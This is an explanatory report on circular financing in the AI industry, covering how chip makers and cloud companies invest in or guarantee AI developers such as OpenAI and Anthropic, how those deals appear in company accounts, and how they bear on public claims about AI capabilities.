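# Circular financing in the AI industry and its effect on claims about what AI can do

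## Who sells, buys and invests in AI, and what a capability claim is

Companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models need a great deal of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train models and run them for users. They buy most of it from a few suppliers. Since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many of those suppliers have also invested in their customers. A chip maker or cloud company puts money into an AI developer, which spends much of it on the investor's chips or computing capacity. This is usually called circular financing. Most worries about it are financial, particularly whether the sales reflect real demand and who loses money if demand falls short. But the deals also give both sides a stake in what other people believe AI can do, and much of what people hear on the subject comes from these companies.

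### The layers of the industry

In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith simplifies the supply chain to chip makers, who sell to cloud companies, who sell to AI developers. That is nearly enough, but it helps to split the cloud companies into two groups and add the customers who ultimately pay for AI.

Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large models. AMD is its best-known rival. Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy such chips in huge numbers, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Cloud companies of this size are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller cloud providers that, according to the trade publication Capacity, do almost nothing except rent out GPUs for AI work. They often buy the chips with borrowed money,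 and Quartz describes neoclouds borrowing billions with Nvidia hardware as collateral.

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train their own large models on rented compute and sell access to them. Their end customers include people with monthly subscriptions, businesses that pay by use, and software companies that build products on a developer's model. In this chain, only end customers pay because they want to use AI. The rest of the money is either their payments being passed on to suppliers or capital from investors and lenders who hope those payments will grow.

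Real companies operate in more than one layer. Google rents out cloud capacity, sells chips and trains its own models, and its parent company, Alphabet, holds a stake in Anthropic, which competes with those models. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these ties systematically in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They collected over 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract the business relationships in them, which involved about 9,700 organisations. They treat the result as a network because the same firm can be the supplier in one relationship and the customer in the next, and where the links form a closed loop, no firm is upstream of the rest. Their map leaves out undisclosed deals, and its coverage is densest around the big developers.

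The most important role here is that of the supplier-investor, a company that sells chips or compute to an AI developer and also holds shares in it or backs its debts.

### Following a dollar

Suppose a pension fund pays $1 for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends 70 cents on renting compute and the rest on salaries and other costs. The cloud company that receives the 70 cents spends 40 cents on chips, which the chip maker records as sales, and the rest goes to electricity, buildings and profit. These proportions are invented, and the real ones differ from company to company. Often the cloud company buys the chips first, perhaps with a loan, and the developer's payments cover the cost over the following years.

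That example would be circular if the investor were the chip maker instead of the pension fund. The chip maker would pay $1 for shares and get 40 cents back as sales. Whether the investment created those sales depends on what the developer would have done without it. If no one else would have bought the shares, the developer would have rented less compute and the chip maker would have sold fewer chips. If other investors would have bought the same shares at the same price, the developer would have rented the same compute anyway, and the chip maker's investment would have affected who owns the developer but not how many chips were sold. An outsider who sees only the investment and the sale can't distinguish these cases.

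Microsoft's backing of OpenAI is the standard real-world example of circular financing. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $10 billion after ChatGPT became popular, and that OpenAI became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon and Alphabet later did much the same with Anthropic.

### Circular financing, vendor financing and round-tripping

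In the broad sense, circular financing is any arrangement in which a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys from the supplier. The US Federal Reserve described a more specific pattern in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. According to a Chinese-language account of that report, 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed observed that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips that a borrower has pledged as security for a loan. If the borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than a stated minimum, the GPU maker covers the shortfall, which makes lenders more willing to fund purchases of its GPUs. The Fed added that hyperscalers and GPU designers often buy shares in the smaller companies they support in this way. The Fed called this combination of credit support and share ownership circular financing. It can leave the large companies with more to lose than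 their balance sheets suggest, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) also reports.

This description doesn't include a motive, but other writers are less neutral. Cen and colleagues give the example of company A investing in B, which invests in C, which invests in A, "to inflate market value". Built In, a technology careers site, uses "round-trip" as another word for circular deals in general. Defining circular financing as inflation is unhelpful because it assumes that a deal inflates something before anyone has examined it. It's better to keep the broad term neutral and use separate terms for ordinary and fraudulent deals.

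The ordinary case is vendor financing, in which a seller lends a customer the money to buy its product or supports the customer's borrowing from somebody else. Car makers do this through their lending arms. The customer gets a product it wants and owes money for it, while the seller makes a sale and accepts the risk that the customer won't pay. A GPU maker's residual value guarantee is vendor financing. Buying shares in the customer isn't, and it changes what the seller would like people to believe. A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, so it mainly wants the customer to stay solvent, whereas a shareholder gains whenever other people decide that the customer is worth more.

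In round-tripping, companies make paired transactions with no real business purpose to inflate their reported revenue. Smith illustrates this with two invented startups, Aegnor and Beleg, which secretly agree to buy advertising space on each other's websites. Both report higher revenue, the cash ends up where it began, and investors who look only at revenue may pay too much for both companies. Smith notes that the secret collusion makes this illegal, and that it happened occasionally during the dotcom boom of the late 1990s.

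A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine cancelling the payments in both directions. Aegnor and Beleg would lose only their reported growth, whereas an AI developer would lose compute that it uses to train models and serve customers. The distinction is less clear when a supplier's money leads a developer to order more compute than it would otherwise have wanted, because there was no independent demand for the excess. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Smith quotes, suspects that some of the industry's apparent revenue is the same money going round. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that the deals make strategic sense and aren't financial engineering. These views are compatible if they're about different deals, or different parts of one deal. Finding out would require the terms, but the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own,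 has complained that companies often disclose them poorly (Quartz, 2026).

### Five kinds of capability claim

A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do now, or will be able to do by some date. Statements about orders, sales or the demand for chips don't count, although an executive may make both kinds of statement in the same interview. There are at least five kinds of capability claim. They have different audiences, and some are much easier to disprove than others.

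**Test scores.** A developer might report that its model correctly answered 90% of the questions on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Researchers, rival developers and technical buyers read such scores closely, while most other people see them in news stories or rankings. If the benchmark and the model are both available, an outsider can rerun the test under the same conditions, and a clearly lower result counts against the claim. Even an accurate score is poor evidence of ability if the model's training data included the questions and answers.

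In a **demonstration**, the developer shows a system doing something, live or on video. Demonstrations reach customers, journalists and shareholders who have no interest in benchmarks. A genuine demonstration proves that the system succeeded at least once. A demonstration is false if a person secretly steered the system or if editing hid its failures. The more common doubt is about how often the system succeeds. To judge that, viewers need to know how many attempts came before the one shown, or be able to repeat the task.

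A company may make claims about its own use of AI, such as that AI writes most of its code or that its engineers get twice as much done. These claims appeal to investors and to corporate customers who wonder whether they would see the same gains, and they interest governments that want to know how fast AI research is speeding up. The company holds all the evidence that would refute them, including code histories, staffing figures and records of finished work, so a refutation would probably have to come from a former employee, a court case or an auditor with access. The claims can also be ambiguous, since "code that AI wrote" can cover both a line that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool and a program that an AI system planned and tested by itself.

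A **forecast** is a claim that AI will be able to do some task by some date. Investors and lenders listen to forecasts because they are deciding whether to pay for data centres that will open years later, and governments listen because laws take a long time to write. If the forecaster named a date and an observable result, the forecast fails if the date passes without that result. Before then, a critic can attack the reasoning, or show that the forecaster privately believed something else, but can't show that the prediction is wrong. A forecast that something will happen "within a few years" is almost impossible to disprove, and so is a single forecast that something is 60% likely.

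**Declarations of milestones.** The most prominent milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people across most tasks. A declaration that a company has reached it would attract worldwide attention and could also have contractual consequences, because some contracts include terms tied to such milestones. The declaration is as checkable as a benchmark score if there is a written definition and an agreed test. Otherwise, a critic and a company can agree on every fact about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

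A single announcement often mixes these kinds of claim. For example, an executive might cite a test score that can be checked to support a forecast that can't be checked yet, and the audience may give the forecast some of the score's credibility.

### Why valuations depend on the claims

AI developers and their suppliers commit to compute years before they receive the revenue meant to pay for it. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from the cloud company Oracle, in a deal that Quartz puts at up to $300 billion over five years from 2027. That averages $60 billion a year if OpenAI uses all of it. Oracle has to build the data centres before it can collect, and has turned to bond markets and private lenders to fund them. OpenAI has to find customers or further investors to cover its payments. Such commitments extend beyond these two companies. *The Fed's first close look at the AI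 buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven large technology firms have signed over $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet.

When most of a company's profits lie in the future, its value today is largely a matter of how big people expect those profits to be, how likely and how soon. A simple calculation shows how sensitive this is. Imagine a developer that will either earn a single payoff of $100 billion in ten years or earn nothing, with even odds. If investors want a 10% annual return, the company is worth

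0.5 × $100 billion ÷ 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $19.3 billion.

If a capability claim persuades investors that the chance of success is 60%, the value rises to about $23.1 billion. If it instead persuades them that the payoff will come in eight years, with the odds unchanged, the value rises to about $23.3 billion. In both cases the company is worth a fifth more, although it has gained no customers. The value can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told DW that "AI cash flows are long dated", so a rise in interest rates could hurt these companies badly. In May 2026 an advisory panel to the New York Fed (2026) discussed whether the gap between immediate spending and uncertain revenue amounts to a new kind of "duration risk" for lenders.

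Current revenue is also evidence about the future, so investors have to take less on trust when a developer's sales are growing fast. But sales of today's models are limited evidence of whether much more capable ones will exist in 2030, and investors who want to know that have to rely partly on capability claims. The claims that bear most directly on distant profits are forecasts, which nobody can check at the time of the investment. Test scores are easier to check but further removed from revenue.

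Belief in a forecast can also help it come true. Investors who expect rapid progress provide money, companies use it to buy compute, and more compute generally produces better models. A forecast that a company made to raise funds might therefore turn out right partly because investors believed it.

The question is whether developers and supplier-investors describe AI as more capable, or less, than they would if they had no financial stake in it, and if so, how an outsider could tell without access to the models, contracts or internal records. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it isn't by itself evidence that the claim is false, because a developer that has made a real advance has the same reason to announce it as one that needs investors to think it has.

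## The forms of circular deals: shares, warrants, guarantees and compute contracts

A supplier can support an AI developer by buying its shares, by guaranteeing its rent, or by giving it rights to the supplier's own shares. Many of these arrangements come with a long-term compute contract. They differ in what has to happen before anyone pays, and in who loses money if the developer fails. News reports often blur these differences and can describe a letter of intent, a signed guarantee or a completed payment as "a $100 billion deal".

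Companies usually give the size of a compute deal as the electrical power the computers will draw, measured in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear power plant produces about 1 GW, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

### Buying shares

When a supplier buys shares in a developer, it becomes a part owner, and the developer never has to repay the cash. If the developer fails, its lenders, landlords and other creditors are paid first, and shareholders usually get nothing.

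Nvidia's investment in OpenAI took this form, but it was much smaller than the companies had first suggested. In September 2025 they announced a letter of intent, an outline of a proposed deal that usually isn't binding. Under the plan, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia listed the partnership among the highlights of its quarterly results that November. Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025) reported that in early December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the companies still hadn't signed the deal. By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026).

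Nvidia instead invested $30 billion for about 3.5% of OpenAI, in a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. Huang's description of the letter was fair, since a promise to invest "up to" $100 billion allows for investing nothing. But anyone who took the September announcement to mean that OpenAI would receive the full $100 billion overestimated the investment by $70 billion.

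How much Nvidia would lose if OpenAI failed depends on how OpenAI spends the $30 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that the company mainly uses the money it raises to buy Nvidia GPUs, according to The News International. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. At that margin, if OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia chips, directly or through cloud companies, the chips would cost Nvidia about $7.5 billion to supply. Nvidia would lose only that amount if its OpenAI shares then became worthless.

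That assumes nobody else wanted the chips. If Nvidia could have sold all of them to other customers, it would have earned the same revenue without buying any shares, and the investment would have cost it the full $30 billion. Supporting sales by buying shares therefore costs more when chips are scarce than when they're plentiful.

### Guaranteeing a lease

A guarantee costs the supplier nothing upfront and may never cost it anything. It can also be far larger than any share purchase. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a data centre that OpenAI wanted to lease in southern Ohio. Axios, summarising the reports, added that Nvidia was also considering a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Both deals were still under discussion, although The News International wrote that Nvidia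 had "practically agreed" to guarantee OpenAI's payments. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day.

On 14 August the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion because investors were worried about the risk, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Three days later Nvidia signed guarantees capped at a combined $105 billion.

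Fortune (2026) compared the signed figure with the reported one and found a gap of $145 billion. Most of that gap reflects a smaller project. The July figure was for the whole campus, which should eventually hold about 8 GW of computing equipment. The signed guarantees cover the first 4.25 GW. At the rate implied by the July reports, 4.25 GW would have needed a guarantee of about $133 billion:

$250 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ $133 billion.

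About $117 billion of the reduction came from covering less of the campus, and about $28 billion from offering less support per gigawatt. Nvidia kept an option to support the rest of the campus later, so it postponed much of the larger plan rather than abandoning it. If it used that option at the rate it signed for in August, its total guarantee would rise to roughly $200 billion.

#### What sets off a payment

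The campus, called PORTS-Pike, is on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build it and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. SB Energy has to borrow to build, and its lenders need to believe that OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. OpenAI is unprofitable and has no investment-grade credit rating, which would indicate a low risk of default, so Nvidia's promise makes up for OpenAI's weak credit.

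The promise covers "land, power and shell", which means the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, but not the computers inside. It can take effect if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or if OpenAI fails to make its lease payments. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*, Nvidia can then choose to take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale, or wait for up to a year while covering project costs.

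If the site finds a new tenant or buyer, Nvidia pays only the shortfall:

payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered from the new lease or sale.

Nvidia pays the amount by which the recovery falls short of the guaranteed value, and nothing if the recovery is larger. As a hypothetical example, suppose the guaranteed minimum value of one group of buildings is $10 billion when OpenAI defaults. If a new tenant signs a lease worth $8 billion, Nvidia pays $2 billion. If no tenant comes forward and a sale raises $3 billion, Nvidia pays $7 billion. The real guaranteed value consists of data-centre, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*.

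Nvidia announced the guarantees in a Form 8-K, the notice that US-listed companies file after important events. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that the notice left out the schedule of guaranteed values. State of AI considers the schedule more important than the $105 billion cap, because the cap is the most Nvidia could pay, while the schedule would help show what it's likely to pay. The cap is still useful to an investor who wants to know whether the deal could ruin Nvidia.

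The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this residual value guarantee to the one behind a car lease. The comparison fits the formula well, but the title overstates the case, because Nvidia's own account of the deal, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on residual value.

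#### When the guarantee starts and ends

Nvidia had none of the $105 billion at risk on the day it signed. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the relevant lease begins, according to Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy plans to build the data centres in nine phases and expects to finish the first in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure grows as phases open, and the amount guaranteed for each phase should shrink over that phase's 20-year lease.

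Kress said in November 2026 that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee, so SB Energy and its lenders carry the risk that the campus never opens. Nvidia would still lose money, because it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the developer some months earlier. OpenAI therefore already owns part of its future landlord, and Nvidia, which guarantees the lease, will too.

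A guarantee ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under the lease's terms, if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, or on some other customary grounds. Because the guarantee ends once lenders trust the tenant, it is mainly a substitute for that trust, as State of AI argues. Nvidia gives much the same reason for offering it, saying that AI developers may have strong demand and fast-growing revenue but are growing faster than their "long-term credit profiles can support".

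#### Who would bear the loss

OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify" Nvidia for everything Nvidia pays under the guarantee. State of AI considers this promise nearly worthless because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. That's right if OpenAI is insolvent, since Nvidia would then be one creditor among many. But a solvent OpenAI could also trigger the guarantee by missing payments, for instance because it no longer wants the site. Nvidia could then pursue OpenAI for the full amount, which makes it expensive for OpenAI to abandon the site while it is solvent.

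If OpenAI collapsed, Nvidia's loss would depend on how easily SB Energy could find another tenant. Nvidia argues that SB Energy could find one, because cloud companies, other AI developers and many businesses use Nvidia's chips and could move in. State of AI replies that the site would need a new tenant at the worst possible time. If OpenAI can't pay its rent, other developers may be struggling too, and few companies would sign a 20-year lease for 4.25 GW in rural Ohio.

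Both arguments depend on why OpenAI failed. If it had lost its customers to a competitor, that competitor might need this kind of site, and Nvidia could pay very little. If demand for AI in general had been weaker than expected, Nvidia would face large payments on the guarantee while its chip sales were also falling, and its shareholders would bear both losses at once. No one has ever tried to find a new tenant for a campus of this size, so there's no past example for estimating the recovery.

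In return for taking this risk, Nvidia gets a nearly exclusive site. In the title of its announcement, Nvidia (2026) describes the campus as hosting its equipment "exclusively", but it adds "subject to limited exceptions" in its quarterly report. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, though this is not an order. It expects several generations over 20 years. The guarantee doesn't cover the computers, so OpenAI still has to find the money for them.

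The deal fits the broad sense of circular financing because Nvidia is guaranteeing its own customer's lease. Nvidia denies that the deal is circular financing, on the grounds that "OpenAI will pay the lease." OpenAI probably will if things go well, but that doesn't address the critics' question of whether SB Energy could have borrowed the money without Nvidia's support. The guarantee would have little purpose if SB Energy could have borrowed as cheaply without it.

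### Paying customers with warrants

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 GW of AMD's GPUs over several years. To attract OpenAI, AMD gave it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually once certain conditions hold.

OpenAI can't use the whole warrant at once. It gains the right to the first batch of shares when the first gigawatt of chips arrives, and to later batches as its purchases approach 6 GW. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones of its own. If all these conditions hold, the sums are:

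cost to OpenAI: 160 million × $0.01 = $1.6 million

value of the shares: 160 million × $600 = $96 billion.

The $96 billion is what the shares would be worth at AMD's final target share price. They would be worth more if the price rose further, and OpenAI may receive only some of them, or none. It's therefore misleading to say either that AMD "gave OpenAI $96 billion" or that the warrant is worth only what OpenAI has received so far.

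The warrant works like a volume discount that AMD pays in shares. $96 billion over 6 GW is $16 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's estimate for Ohio implies that its own systems bring in roughly $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. AMD's prices may be different, but at any plausible price, OpenAI would get back a large part of what it spent. It could sell the shares as it receives them and buy more chips with the proceeds, in which case stock market investors would be paying for part of its compute.

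AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares would increase the total by about a tenth and each existing share would then represent a smaller part of the company. They would bear the full cost only if OpenAI had bought 6 GW of chips and AMD's share price had reached $600, and most of them would be happy with that result. If OpenAI failed early, it would never gain the right to the remaining shares. AMD would lose the sales it expected, and perhaps money spent preparing for them, but it would have no investment in OpenAI to write off.

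AMD made a similar deal with Meta in February 2026, again for 6 GW of chips and a warrant for up to 160 million shares. Meta's advertising business is highly profitable, so it didn't need AMD's help to pay for chips. This makes it more likely that AMD uses warrants mainly to win large customers from Nvidia. OpenAI's warrant may also be meant to win a large customer, while helping one that is short of money.

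### Shares that come with a compute contract

In deals between cloud companies and AI developers, the cloud company usually buys shares in the developer at the same time as the developer signs a long contract for computing capacity. Amazon and OpenAI announced the largest deal of this kind in February 2026, with a headline investment of $50 billion. GeekWire examined Amazon's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that the money came in two very different parts.

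Amazon had to pay the first $15 billion by 31 March 2026. It can invest the other $35 billion at any time, but must do so only if one of two events occurs. If OpenAI tells Amazon that it has filed for a stock market flotation, Amazon must buy the remaining shares within a few weeks, or shortly after the filing becomes public if that is later. The other event is a milestone that is redacted in the filing that discloses these terms. If neither event has happened by the end of 2028, the obligation lapses.

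The second part is exactly $34,999,999,447.98. GeekWire explains that the share price didn't divide evenly into $35 billion, which suggests that the contract fixes both the number of shares and the price. If so, Amazon has something close to an option. It can buy early at the old price if OpenAI becomes much more valuable, or wait if OpenAI's value falls, unless one of the two events forces it to buy. A failing company would struggle to go public, so the known trigger is more likely to make Amazon pay the $35 billion when OpenAI is doing well than when it's in trouble.

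On the same day, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. It also agreed to use 2 GW of capacity on Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. The filings show that the two sides of the deal are linked, because Amazon no longer has to invest the $35 billion if the companies' collaboration agreement ends. Neither that agreement nor the cloud contract is public.

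Without seeing the cloud contract, outsiders can't tell how much of the $100 billion OpenAI would owe if it changed its mind. Many large supply agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes payment whether or not it uses what it ordered. Others let the buyer cancel or postpone. The difference matters a great deal if the developer survives but grows more slowly than it hoped. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer then pays for idle computers, while under the other kind the cloud company is left with them. If the developer goes bankrupt, the difference hardly matters, because a take-or-pay claim becomes one more unpaid debt.

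If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose the value of its OpenAI shares, any money OpenAI still owed it and the future payments it had planned on. It could rent the Trainium capacity to another company. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it already trains its models on Trainium, but it might not want another 2 GW at that moment, for the same reasons as in Ohio.

A developer can also offer a compute contract in exchange for something other than cash. Microsoft used to have a right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right and let OpenAI develop products with other companies, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That commitment to Microsoft helped make the Amazon deal possible.

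#### Anthropic's four supplier-investors

Anthropic has made similar arrangements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon announced a first investment of $4 billion in September 2023 and had doubled its commitment by the end of 2024. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years.

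Google's investment that month had the same structure, with $10 billion first and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Google also supplies Anthropic with tensor processing units, the AI chips that Google designs. The Next Web reports that Google backed Anthropic in July 2026 with an arrangement similar to Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI.

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's money can therefore return to it through Anthropic and Microsoft. Even if both suppliers invested the maximum, their $15 billion would cover only half of Anthropic's commitment, and the rest would have to come from customers or other investors.

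GeekWire later wrote that Microsoft had invested $5 billion in Anthropic in 2025. Microsoft may have paid the full amount by then, but the announcement described an investment of "up to" $5 billion. Those two words are easy to omit, and without them readers may mistake the maximum for the amount paid.

If Anthropic failed, each supplier would lose the value of its shares and a large customer. The losses would differ, because Nvidia could redirect undelivered chips, while a cloud company would have to find new customers for the data centres it had already built for Anthropic.

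### Supporting neoclouds

Neoclouds have even more trouble borrowing than the big AI developers, because most are young companies whose main assets are chips that lose value quickly. Nvidia benefits from their survival because they buy its chips and offer an alternative to Amazon and Google, which design their own.

Nscale, a British neocloud, gave Nvidia warrants in return for a guarantee of its lease, whereas AMD, as the supplier, gave its warrant to the customer. Nscale's warrants are a fee for the risk Nvidia takes on, like the fee a bank would charge for a guarantee, but in the form of a right to buy shares. If the neocloud succeeds, Nvidia gains from the warrants as well as from the chips it sells, but if it fails, the warrants are worthless and Nvidia may also have to pay the landlord.

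Nvidia has given similar guarantees to other neoclouds. According to its quarterly report, it could lose at most $3.5 billion on all of them, a thirtieth of the cap on the Ohio guarantee. The neoclouds have placed $712 million against that loss in escrow, an account that a third party holds until it is clear who is owed the money under the contract. Nvidia's exposure declines over five to seven years as the neoclouds pay their rent.

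Nvidia also supports some neoclouds that buy its systems by committing to pay for cloud services that run on them. If a neocloud finds a customer willing to pay more for the capacity, it can sell to that customer instead, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks. Nvidia may then receive a share of the revenue.

In effect, Nvidia sets a minimum on the neocloud's income. A lender that hesitates to finance a building full of GPUs with no tenants may agree to if Nvidia has committed to be the tenant of last resort. In July 2026 these commitments stood at $36 billion, about ten times the neocloud lease guarantees. A guarantee costs Nvidia money only if the neocloud defaults, but under a capacity agreement Nvidia can owe money to a solvent neocloud that can't find enough customers.

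### What the companies announced and what they signed

Headline figures tend to be larger than the amounts the companies have firmly committed. Nvidia invested 30% of the sum in its letter of intent with OpenAI. The first payment in Amazon's deal with OpenAI was also 30% of the headline figure, and the first payments to Anthropic in April 2026 were 25% of Google's total and 20% of Amazon's. Google and Amazon may eventually pay the rest, and the conditions attached to it might be sensible protection for them. But a conditional $30 billion can't pay for a data centre until someone meets the condition or a lender advances money against the commitment.

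Compute contracts need the same care. A developer may promise to spend $100 billion over eight or ten years, but its revenue could grow tenfold or collapse in that time, and the public usually can't see the terms on which it could cancel.

The table lists each deal's headline beside its terms. "Signed" means the parties have a contract, and "paid" means the supplier has transferred the money.

| Deal | Headline | Terms | Status |
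|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | Up to $100 billion (September 2025) | Letter of intent with no obligation to invest; replaced by a $30 billion purchase | $100 billion: letter of intent only. $30 billion: paid |
| Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's Ohio leases | $250 billion (press reports, July 2026) | At most $105 billion, for the first 4.25 GW, after a default and any recovery | Signed August 2026; takes effect in phases from 2028 |
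| Nvidia finances OpenAI's chip purchases | $350 billion (press reports, July 2026) | None published with the August guarantee | Reported talks |
| AMD gives OpenAI a warrant | 6 GW of chips and up to 160 million shares | Shares depend on purchases, AMD's share price and other milestones | Signed October 2025 |
| AMD gives Meta a warrant | 6 GW of chips and up to 160 million shares | Similar conditions | Signed February 2026 |
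| Amazon buys OpenAI shares | $50 billion | $15 billion due by 31 March 2026; $35 billion depends on a flotation, an undisclosed milestone or Amazon's choice | Signed February 2026 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia buy Anthropic shares | Up to $15 billion | Up to $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia, beside a $30 billion compute commitment | Announced November 2025; Microsoft's $5 billion paid, according to GeekWire |
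| Amazon buys more Anthropic shares | Up to $25 billion | $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, beside a compute commitment of over $100 billion | Agreed April 2026 |
| Google buys more Anthropic shares | Up to $40 billion | $10 billion first; up to $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets | Agreed April 2026 |
| Nvidia guarantees Nscale's lease | Lease guarantee in return for warrants | Nvidia pays if Nscale defaults | Signed |

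## How circular deals appear in company accounts, and how much demand they explain

A chip supplier records an investment when it buys shares in a customer and a sale when that customer buys its chips. US accounting rules generally treat these as separate transactions, even if the customer pays for the chips with the money it received for the shares. The supplier can therefore report more revenue and profit from a deal that has left it with less cash.

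### A worked example

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's gross margin is 75%, so the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Its revenue rises by $10 billion and its gross profit by $7.5 billion. Its cash falls by $2.5 billion, because it paid $10 billion for the shares and $2.5 billion to make the chips, and got $10 billion back. (These sums leave out tax and running costs.)

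A year later, the developer sells shares to other investors at a 50% higher price. The chip maker's stake is now worth $15 billion, and the company records a $5 billion gain without receiving any cash. The next year, the developer fails and its shares become worthless.

| Event | Revenue | Profit or loss | Change in cash | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker buys shares and sells chips | $10 billion | +$7.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | $10 billion |
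| Developer raises money at a higher price | 0 | +$5 billion | 0 | $15 billion |
| Developer fails | 0 | −$15 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $10 billion | −$2.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | 0 |

The chip maker lost $2.5 billion over the three years, whether measured by profit or by cash, which is what the chips cost to make. But for the first two years it reported $12.5 billion of profit without having to break any rules. The $10 billion of revenue stays in its records after the failure because the developer did buy the chips and pay for them.

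The sale counts towards revenue and operating profit, while the write-off usually appears further down the income statement, among gains and losses on investments. Many companies also publish an adjusted profit that excludes those gains and losses, so someone who follows only revenue and adjusted profit would see the sale but not the write-off.

If the developer had done well instead, the chip maker could have sold its stake for $15 billion and ended up $12.5 billion ahead in cash, but the first year's accounts would have been the same.

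The developer's accounts make the early years look better still, because the developer treats the chips as an asset and spreads their cost over their useful life. If that's five years, it records a cost of $2 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies together report $5.5 billion of profit on these chips, before any outside customer has paid for AI. If the chip maker owned the developer outright, it would have to combine the two sets of accounts, and the sale would disappear from them. But a shareholder with a small stake, such as Nvidia with about 3.5% of OpenAI, can count the whole sale.

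### Payments to customers and warrants

Accounting rules limit how far a supplier can pay for its own sales. A seller that pays its customer normally has to deduct the payment from revenue, unless it gets something separate in return that is worth the price, such as shares in the customer. If the chip maker in the example had paid $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, the extra $2 billion would in effect have been a discount on the chips, and the chip maker should have reported $8 billion of revenue.

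The shares are hard to value because a private company has no market price. The best evidence is usually what other investors paid at the same time. Nvidia bought its OpenAI shares as part of a $122 billion funding round, which makes it harder to argue that it overpaid to win orders. But the other investors also had to guess what OpenAI was worth, given its uncertain future products. If they relied on an exaggerated claim about what its AI could do, that exaggeration could support Nvidia's reported revenue.

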